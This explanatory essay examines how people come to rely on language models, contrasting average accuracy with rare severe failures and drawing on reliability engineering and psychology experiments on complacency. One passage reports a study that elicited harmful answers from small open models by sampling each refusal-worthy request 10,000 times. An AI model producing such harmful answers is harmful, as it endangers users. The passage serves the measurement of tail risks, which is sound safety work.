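# Reliance on language models: typical performance and rare severe failures

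## What reliance on a language model is, and why average accuracy misleads

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write by training on a very large body of text. Assistants that run on such models answer questions, draft documents, write code and carry out tasks in other software. They are usually right but sometimes wrong, so everyone who uses one has to decide how much of its work to check, and may gradually check less. Suppose an office manager has a model read suppliers' invoices and enter the amounts. In the first week she compares every entry with the invoice and finds them all correct. In the second week she compares one in ten. A month later she looks only when a figure seems odd. This is reasonable, since checking takes time and the model has done well. But she has only learned how the model does on ordinary invoices, and the mistake that could seriously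 hurt the firm may be of a kind that doesn't show up in a month of ordinary invoices.

Reliance on a language model means acting on its output without checking it, or with less checking than before. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behavior from trust, which is an attitude, and notes that people may also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload.

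Overreliance is reliance beyond what the model's reliability and the cost of its errors justify. Experimenters use a narrower definition because they need something they can count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is then the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. The review also notes that people can do well with a very accurate system by accepting everything, which is compliance rather than judgement. The office manager's good results in the second month are an example of this.

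Typical performance is how well a model does on most uses, as shown by an average score or a user's everyday experience. A rare severe failure is an output or action that occurs in a small share of uses and does far more harm than an ordinary error. Severity is how much harm a failure does, regardless of how often it happens. Some failures are also silent: they look like normal results, and nobody notices them at the time. An invoice total with two digits swapped, for example, is much easier to miss than a program crash. Users also count silent failures as successes, so their record of the model's performance is better than its actual performance.

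### Two assistants with the same accuracy

Suppose a firm uses two assistants, A and B, 10,000 times each. Each is right in 99% of uses, so each makes 100 errors. A's errors cost $10 each. Of B's errors, 99 cost $10 each and one costs $100,000.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Errors | 100 | 100 |
| Total loss | $1,000 | $100,990 |
| Average loss per use | $0.10 | about $10.10 |

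The accuracy score doesn't help in choosing between them. Experience doesn't help much more, because after 300 uses, a user of either A or B has probably seen about three $10 errors and nothing worse.

Suppose a check costs $1 per use and catches every error, so checking everything costs $10,000. That isn't worth it for A, where the check saves only $1,000, but it is for B, where it saves $100,990. So a person who stops checking A is behaving sensibly, while a person who stops checking B is overrelying. Neither has seen the one event that distinguishes B from A, so both had the same experience, and they reasoned from it in the same way.

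These numbers are invented, and real losses are rarely so easy to price, but the complaint behind them is established. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that a mean success rate for agents (models that take actions through other software) counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of files. They borrow a formula from safety engineering, in which risk is the probability of a violation times its expected severity if it happens. That gives 0.01 × $10 for A and 0.01 × $1,009.90 for B. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. That seems right, since expected loss is itself an average, and computing it for B requires already knowing about the $100,000 error. In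 their tests, most violations were mild and severe ones were rare, and an average is least informative when failures follow that pattern.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats average benchmark accuracy (the score on a standard set of test tasks) as a measure of capability, not a claim about reliability. A reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from the exact configuration in use, none of which a figure such as "99% accurate" provides. A new model version or a changed prompt may invalidate that evidence.

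Even leaving severity aside, average accuracy can make a model look more reliable than it is in use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents a model's knowledge as anchor points with uneven gaps between them. A random task is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one because wide gaps take up more room. If one gap is 1 unit wide and another is 9, the average gap is 5 units wide, but the gap a random task lands in is 8.2 units wide on average. Users therefore meet more error than they would expect from the average gap. This is a theoretical result about a simplified model, not a measurement, but it gives one reason why a product can feel worse than its test results.

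### Why the same question can get different answers

Even if a language model has handled a type of invoice correctly before, the office manager can't count on it to do so again, as they mostly could with ordinary software. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called a decoder then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Each step builds on the tokens already chosen, so a different draw early on can change the whole answer. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that, given the same message, asks a clarifying question on one run, looks up the account on another and recommends escalation on a third. Answers vary even when engineers set the decoder always to take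 the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces this mainly to how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up numbers, which affects the result because of rounding. Live databases and web pages also change between runs.

The wording of a question can also affect whether a model answers it correctly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned off random sampling and gave 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, several paraphrases of the same factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but for some models and question sets, rewording changed whether the answer was right on up to 23% of the questions. Gains on some questions cancelled losses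 on others, so the average barely reflected changes that an individual user would have noticed at once. These models are no longer the strongest, and the exact figures will have changed.

### Where people expect errors and where models make them

A user of assistant B could still do well by checking only the dangerous uses, if she could tell which those were. People have some skill at this with human colleagues. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that human errors occur at the edges of a person's knowledge, cluster together, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Institutions have designed checks around these patterns, such as counting the surgical instruments after an operation. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors are spread more evenly over subjects and are stated with full confidence,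 so a model that can correctly explain what makes a product profitable might still get wrong what money is. They think these errors differ from human ones more in their weirdness than in their frequency or severity.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models, up to and including GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing, and scored each item by how hard people expected it to be. Items that people find hard were, on the whole, harder for the models as well, but the researchers found no general level of difficulty below which the models could be trusted. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. Early models often failed visibly, by giving no usable answer, whereas later ones failed silently, by giving plausible wrong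 answers that people checking the output frequently missed.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on questions that most people find easy. The five best got 96% to 98% right on a single try, so failures on easy tasks have become uncommon among the best models. The remaining failures don't follow human difficulty. People did worst on mathematical and language questions and best on visual ones, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. For example, people had trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects in a picture. However, the researchers had picked questions that some model had already failed, so the correlation describes which easy tasks go wrong and can't establish that easy tasks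 in general are riskier than hard ones.

The same data partly contradict Schneier and Sanders. The errors clustered, with 73% of wrong answers coming from misread images, and they were not especially weird. In about 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such errors are still a concern, because a reader who would notice a claim that cabbages eat goats could miss a count of 11 instead of 12.

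Other studies find that questions people find harder also tend to be harder for models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which uses Dutch word puzzles, accuracy generally rose with the number of people who got an item right. One mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. (The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three got wrong.) In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), average accuracy on French trivia fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones. On the topics where the models were weakest, though, they stayed near chance even on beginner questions, while five French speakers got gradually worse as the questions got harder. Perhaps human difficulty predicts model difficulty fairly well within a familiar kind of task but poorly across different kinds, though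 the next experiment shows that even this has exceptions.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 problems from school mathematics tests to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem was uncorrelated with how hard people found it. Participants who had to predict its results still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. In a follow-up, participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or the AI and saw the result each time. The AI was right 66% of the time on easy and hard problems alike, while people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones right, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. By the end, 34% of participants gave the AI every problem when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain black box. Each group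 had fewer than 60 people, but the results suggest that people naturally infer from an AI's success on hard problems that it can also solve easy ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people generalising from what a model had got right or wrong to what else it could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people chose for them, because success on some tasks encouraged people to use them for others where they failed.

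How people react after seeing a failure is less clear. Dreyfuss and Raux found that a failure on an easy problem lowered expectations more than a failure on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people used an AI to generate diagrams. The researchers expected a similar result. More errors did lead to less use, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The tasks differ enough that both results may hold.

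An answer gives little warning that it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, so readers can mistake fluency for accuracy. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses. Asking the model how hard a task is doesn't help much either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated each task's difficulty without solving it. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but for the others, their ratings were barely related to whether they succeeded.

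Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. But a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks can be well calibrated on average and still report 80% confidence on every task, including the ones it fails. To know which outputs to check, a user needs confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and recent models showed no clear improvement in this on one of the study's two benchmarks.

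How, then, do people come to stop checking, and what can reveal the rare severe failure before they do?

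## What a record of success can prove about rare failures

People usually stop checking a model because it has worked well so far. Simple arithmetic shows how much a run of good results proves about how often the model fails.

Suppose a model fails badly with the same probability p every time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run without a failure is very unlikely. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves open, set the chance of such a run at some low figure, conventionally 5%, and solve for p:

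(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the zero-failure bound: the highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with n trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 in 34 |
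| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 334 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1 in 334,000 |

If the office manager with the invoices checked 100 entries in her first week and found them all correct, she can rule out that the model gets more than about one in 34 wrong. That helps if she worries about ordinary slips. But she has learned almost nothing about a failure that comes once in 10,000 uses, because a model with that flaw would still get all 100 entries right 99 times out of 100. Even the last row of the table gives limited assurance about a popular model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that gets a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will fail about once a day.

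The bound is an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be far lower. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the trials started. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both.

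### Two hundred employees with the same model

Suppose a model fails badly once in 10,000 uses. An employee who uses it 5,000 times a year, or about 20 times per working day, has about a 61% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of getting through the year without a bad failure. A firm with 200 such employees uses the model a million times a year and has about 100 bad failures.

On average, 121 of the 200 people see no failure, 61 see one and 18 see two or more. If they estimated the failure rate from their own records, the 121 would put it at zero, the 61 at one in 5,000, which is twice the true rate, and the 18 at one in 2,500 or worse. Nobody's record can match the true rate of half a failure a year, because people see only whole numbers of failures. All this assumes that people notice every failure. If most failures go unnoticed, nearly everyone's record will show none.

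A clean year still gives an employee fair grounds to trust the model for her own next year, but very poor grounds to trust it across the firm. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that if a program has run without failure for a time t₀, someone with no prior opinion about it should put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has lasted 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The same formula can count uses instead of hours, so after 5,000 uses without failure in a year, the employee should give herself even odds of another clean year, which is slightly pessimistic but reasonable. For the firm's next million uses, the same record gives a chance of 5,000/1,005,000, or about 0.5%, of no failure at all.

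### When checking pays

Whether to go on checking depends on money as well as odds. A check pays when its cost is below the failure rate times the loss from a failure times the chance that the check catches the failure:

cost of a check < p × L × d

Suppose a bad failure costs the firm $50,000, a check takes $1 of an employee's time, and a check catches 80% of bad failures. At one failure in 10,000 uses, a check saves 0.0001 × $50,000 × 0.8 = $4 on average, so the employees should check everything. Over a year the firm would spend $1 million on checks and avoid $4 million of the $5 million that failures would otherwise cost it.

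At these prices, checking costs more than it saves once the failure rate drops below one in 40,000. Under the zero-failure bound, showing a rate that low takes 120,000 uses without a failure. One employee would take 24 years to reach that many uses, and the whole firm about six weeks.

So an employee who stops checking after a clean year wasn't necessarily careless. She would have had an 88% chance of a clean year if the failure rate were exactly one in 40,000, and a 61% chance at the true rate, so a clean year is only weak evidence about whether she should keep checking the model. If she already had decent grounds for trusting it, such as good test results from the vendor, her year gave her no reason to doubt them. But if all 200 employees reason this way and stop checking, the firm is $3 million a year worse off than if they had all continued. The firm's mistake was to let each employee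 decide from her own record, when their combined records were enough to show that they should keep checking.

The rule can also lead a user to stop checking too early. She has to estimate p herself, and she learns about it mostly by checking. If she has seen no failures, she sets p near zero. The right-hand side of the rule is then near zero too, so no check seems worthwhile and she stops. She then misses silent failures, so her estimate stays the same while the evidence for it seems to grow. Excessive trust tends to last longer than excessive caution, because a user who starts out too pessimistic keeps checking and lowers her estimate.

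Unless failures are obvious, an unchecked use doesn't count as a clean trial. An employee who checks her first 500 uses and then stops may think by December that she has 5,000 good results. But the n in her bound is only 400, because she checked 500 uses and each check catches 80% of failures. Her failure rate could therefore be as high as one in 133, though she might think she had ruled out anything above one in 1,667.

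A firm can escape the trap fairly cheaply by having people check a random sample of uses, even when each check looks like a waste of time. Checking one use in 20 would take 50,000 checks a year and cost $50,000. These checks would catch four failures in an average year, with about a 2% chance of catching none. A single employee's share would be 250 checks a year, which would catch a failure only about once in 50 years, so the firm has to pool the results.

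### What breaks the calculation

So far we have assumed that every use carries the same risk, but real failures tend to cluster on certain inputs. Suppose the model never fails on domestic invoices but fails on one in ten of those in a foreign currency, and that one invoice in 1,000 is foreign. The average is still one failure in 10,000 uses. But an employee's 5,000 uses without a failure now include only about five foreign invoices, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. If she moves to handling only foreign invoices, the model will fail badly on about one invoice in ten, despite its thousands of earlier successes. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the reliability of ordinary software depends on the environment in which it is used and varies considerably from one user to another.

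To measure how uneven the risk can be, Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests that models should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1% and 27%. Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Larger models may well do better, and harmful answers are only one kind of failure. Still, testing each request once would have missed most of these failures, and brute-force sampling takes so much computation that researchers look for statistical shortcuts, such as importance sampling.

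Failures may also cluster, for instance when an agent keeps working from the same bad document. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by using a separate probability for a failure that immediately follows another. The assessor then has to state how confident she is that successive trials depend on each other, and in which direction. A count of clean trials doesn't contain that information.

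People also change what they use a model for. Vafa and colleagues found that success on some tasks encourages people to hand over others, which suggests that a good record often leads to uses it doesn't cover. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much of an old record carries over in a rather favourable case, where a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The car stays the same, difficult situations become rarer (9% of the total instead of 14%), and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as only about 120 summer ones. The method is deliberately cautious, since it assumes the worst prior beliefs consistent with what the assessor has stated. But moving a language model from invoices to contracts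 is a much bigger change than moving a car from winter to summer driving.

Meanwhile, the model itself may change. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers alter a model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while customers keep using the same address, and customers' software can then become less accurate, meet more refusals or receive output in the wrong format. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated, and only two published a central list of which dated version each general model name currently refers to. From May 2024, DeepSeek served several successive versions of its model under the name "deepseek-chat".

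*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how often such changes happen. The researchers sent a single letter to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities returned for the next token. They detected 37 changes, so most of the services showed no change in that time. Of those changes, 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The method works only where a provider reveals these probabilities, which 23% of the services on the OpenRouter marketplace did. It can detect even a single step of extra training, so some of the changes may have made no practical difference, and it can't show whether a change made severe failures more or less common.

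### The argument from safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem decades before language models, at much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the software fails on average once every 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

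They also considered the obvious solutions. Finding and fixing bugs doesn't help enough, because testers find the frequent bugs early and the rare ones remain. In one of their examples, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years. Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of a program and use the majority's output. The majority would almost never be wrong if the versions failed independently, but when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Pan and colleagues report a similar problem with agents that run on the same model. So when one copy of a model checks another, the d in the checking rule may be lowest for the failures the check is meant to catch.

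Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from their even-odds formula. An assessor without prior beliefs can give a system an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure only if she has already seen it run that long without failure. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American traffic causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12.5 years to do this. To measure its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Reported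 injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars are no worse on injuries. Testing therefore works well for failures above a certain rate, but becomes impractical fairly quickly below it.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to language models. Butler and Finelli conceded that testers can establish very low failure rates for a system that receives few inputs in use but runs quickly in a test, which describes an office assistant better than a flight computer. They also mentioned that someone has to decide whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), writing that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test itself, such as whether it judges answers correctly, had therefore become more important.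 They also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. For language models, judging the answers seems harder than running the tests. If a grader misses half of all severe failures, a million trials with no reported failures provide only as much evidence as half a million graded without error. If it misses every failure of a particular kind, the trials provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

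### Other grounds for confidence

People board aircraft whose software nobody has tested for a million years, and they are not obviously wrong to do so. Their confidence has to come from something other than the test record.

Evidence from before the test can change how many miles are needed. Kalra and Paddock's calculation considers only a car's mileage. Zhao and colleagues redid it for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver, and found that 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence needs 476 million. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, Phil Koopman called the original calculation dated. A researcher who worked on the revised calculation agreed there that nobody would develop a car without many precautions, but still thought it useful to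 work out what a record proves under ideal conditions, because a safety claim that fails even then was far too optimistic.

The 90% needs its own justification. A developer's reputation provides some, but less than one might think. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, someone who starts out knowing nothing about a method's reliability and then sees it succeed in all n attempts should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row give 90%, if the ninth product resembles the other eight and someone has established that those eight were safe.

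Knowing how the system is built can justify more confidence. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the assessor's confidence might come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by ordinary means. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody can prove the design of the machine-learning parts correct in this way, and that still seems to be true of language models. But a firm can know the ordinary software around the model well, such as the controls on which files the model can open or which payments it can send.

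An update weakens this confidence too. Suppose the first version of the car has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did, because the strong prior evidence was about the first version. A firm whose model provider says only that the new version is "improved" is probably closer to the 80% case.

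The remaining option is to limit the damage a failure can do, so that nobody has to prove a very low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed to be safer than that needed separate protection. Pan and colleagues similarly advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as for a junior operator and restricting its permissions as if it were an untrusted account. Operators can also loosen limits as evidence comes in. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of a release to a cautious estimate from the record so far.

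Suppose the firm with 200 employees has ordinary software outside the model that blocks any payment above $5,000 until a manager approves it, and that this reduces the loss from a bad failure from $50,000 to $5,000. A check then saves 40 cents on average and costs a dollar, so the employees who stopped checking are now right to skip it. The failure rate above which checking is worth its cost rises from one in 40,000 to one in 4,000, and a record a tenth as long is enough to show that the model's failure rate is below that threshold. But this works only for damage that someone can cap. A payment limit is easy to write, but it is much less clear what would limit the damage from a letter that gives a customer the wrong legal deadline.

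## Experiments on how people treat rare failures of machines

The employee who stopped checking after a year without errors had only weak evidence that it was safe to stop. Psychologists studied how people behave in similar situations long before language models existed. They had people choose between gambles, watch gauges in a simulated cockpit, search X-ray images, and bet on a statistical model's forecasts.

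### Learning the odds by trying

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Each student faced three of the six pairs. Half of the students, the readers, saw the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half, the samplers, saw only two buttons, and each press showed one random outcome from the gamble behind that button. Samplers could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point. The first column of the table describes the gamble that contained a rare outcome.

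| Gamble with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Readers who chose it | Samplers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, otherwise 0 | 3 for certain | bad | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, otherwise 0 | lose 3 for certain | bad | 36% | 72% |
| 20% chance of 4, otherwise 0 | 25% chance of 3 | good | 64% | 44% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, otherwise 0 | lose 3 for certain | good | 72% | 44% |
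| 10% chance of 32, otherwise 0 | 3 for certain | good | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32, otherwise 0 | 25% chance of 3 | good | 64% | 12% |

The second row comes closest to the office manager's problem. A certain loss of 3 points is like the effort of a check, and a 10% chance of losing 32 is like the risk of an unchecked failure. Taking the certain loss was slightly better on average, since the gamble lost an average of 3.2 points. 64% of readers took it, but only 28% of samplers did. Samplers also passed up rare good outcomes more often than readers, so a fondness for risk doesn't explain their choices. In every row they chose as if the rare outcome mattered less to them than to readers, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the third.

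Hertwig and colleagues' main explanation is that samplers took too few draws. The median was 15 draws per pair, or about seven from each gamble, and seven draws have a 48% chance of missing a 10% loss. Averaged over the six pairs, 78% of samplers met the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Their choices followed what they had seen. In the second row, all 12 samplers who met the loss less often than expected took the risk, compared with six of the other 13. Those six are 46% of their group, not far above the 36% of readers who took the risk, so most of the gap between samplers and readers seems to come from what people happened to see, though the groups are very small. Later draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%, and a rare outcome is seldom among the most recent draws.

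In this experiment, "rare" meant a probability of 20% or less, and even the rarest outcome was far more common than the firm's one failure in 10,000 uses.

People who read descriptions of rare outcomes took them seriously, but telling employees the failure rate may not be enough when they also learn from experience. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) tested people who had both a full description and repeated experience. Groups of four played a game in which a reckless option gained 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points otherwise. A responsible option always gave 0 points as long as nobody in the group was reckless. Participants chose the reckless option 91% of the time. This is weaker evidence that they neglected the rare loss than it seems, because one reckless player exposes the others to the loss too, and being responsible then gives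 a lower average score than being reckless.

A second version of the game gives better evidence. It had a third option that usually gave players 2 points and otherwise took away 19 or more. Whatever the other players did, this option was riskier than the responsible one and worse on average. Players knew all the odds, and they still chose it 62% of the time, against 22% for the responsible option.

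Plonsky and colleagues also recall that most people who bought new cars in Israel in the late 1990s paid extra for a radio with a detachable panel, which deterred thieves. After two weeks without a theft, most had stopped detaching it. People might likewise heed a notice that a model fails once in 10,000 uses, then disregard it after a short period without a failure. Convenience may work better than warnings. In a nursing home, use of a contact-tracing app more than tripled once the app also saved employees a little time each day.

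The pattern has exceptions. Plonsky and colleagues note that people who sample first and then choose only once, as Hertwig's students did, are sometimes more sensitive to rare extreme outcomes, provided they have seen them.

### Which experiences people go by

People also underweight rare losses that they have seen several times. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, reanalysed an experiment in which 246 online participants made 100 choices in each of two or three tasks. After each choice, they saw the result of every option. One task offered a certain 0.6 points or an option that gave 1.5 points in 94% of rounds and lost 20 in the other 6%, for an average of 0.21. Most participants preferred the second option, although they would have seen the loss about six times in 100 rounds.

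There are two competing explanations. Spektor and Wulff, who had analysed the same data earlier, proposed that people keep one running estimate of each option and adjust it after every result:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest result counts. Fitting the formula to each participant gave an α of 0.85 or more for about 32% of them, meaning they relied almost entirely on the latest result. If α is 0.9, a failure accounts for 90% of the weight in the estimate right after it happens, 9% after one more use and 0.9% after two.

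Erev and colleagues think people remember many past results but consult only a small random sample of them at each choice. If the sample is 10 results, a loss that occurs in 6% of rounds is missing from it 54% of the time.

Erev and colleagues fitted both models to each participant's choices in some tasks and used them to predict the same participant's choices in another task. The sampling model predicted better for 157 of the 246 participants. It also approximately matched how strongly people reacted to the previous round. Participants were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option after a round in which it had paid best than after other rounds. The running-estimate model predicted a difference of 41 points.

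This favours the sampling account but doesn't settle the question. The running estimate did better for about a third of participants, and both models underestimated how often people repeat their last choice. Erev and colleagues don't claim that their model describes what goes on in the mind, and they expect it to fail where results follow an obvious pattern, such as a payoff on every fifth try. They guess that people look for past situations that resemble the present one, and that this looks like random sampling when people can't tell which situations are similar.

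The two accounts predict different behavior from someone who relies on a language model after it fails badly. If she goes by the last result, she will be careful for a use or two and then go back to normal. If she samples her memories, her caution will come and go for as long as she remembers the failure. In both cases she will mostly behave as if it hadn't happened. If she goes by similarity, a foreign invoice might remind her of an earlier failure on another one, but only if she has worked out that the currency was the problem. All of this assumes that she noticed the failure. Participants in these experiments could hardly miss it, because the loss appeared as a number on their screens.

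### Watching a machine that seldom changes

People can know that a machine might fail and still pay less attention to it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how automation complacency, or reduced monitoring of a machine that has worked well so far, affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

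After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. Some of the constant routines were consistently unreliable, so constant reliability itself may dull attention, whether it is high or low. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant.

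The second result isn't very reassuring about language models, because people usually give a model work so that they can do something else. The participants also needed only a second to look at a gauge, and they knew what a malfunction looked like. But finding a wrong deadline in a model's summary of a contract requires reading the contract, so people are probably more tempted to skip the check.

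*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, found that both novices and experts become complacent when using automation, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, a related tendency to miss problems that an aid doesn't flag and to follow its wrong advice.

### Looking for something that is rarely there

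Someone who does check may still miss the failure. The firm's calculation used 80% for d, the chance that a check catches a failure, no matter how rare failures were. Research on visual search suggests that d falls as what people are looking for becomes rarer.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 specialists at an urban hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so at least those seven were not too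 faint to see.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. The radiologists may also have been readier to call an image suspicious in the laboratory, which would explain part of the difference in results. False alarms were somewhat more common there (27% against 20%), but not significantly so.

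Much rarer targets are harder to study because an experiment needs so many trials. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) avoided this problem by using data from a smartphone game whose players search X-rays of luggage for banned items. Detection fell steadily as the logarithm of an item's frequency fell. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, but 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%.

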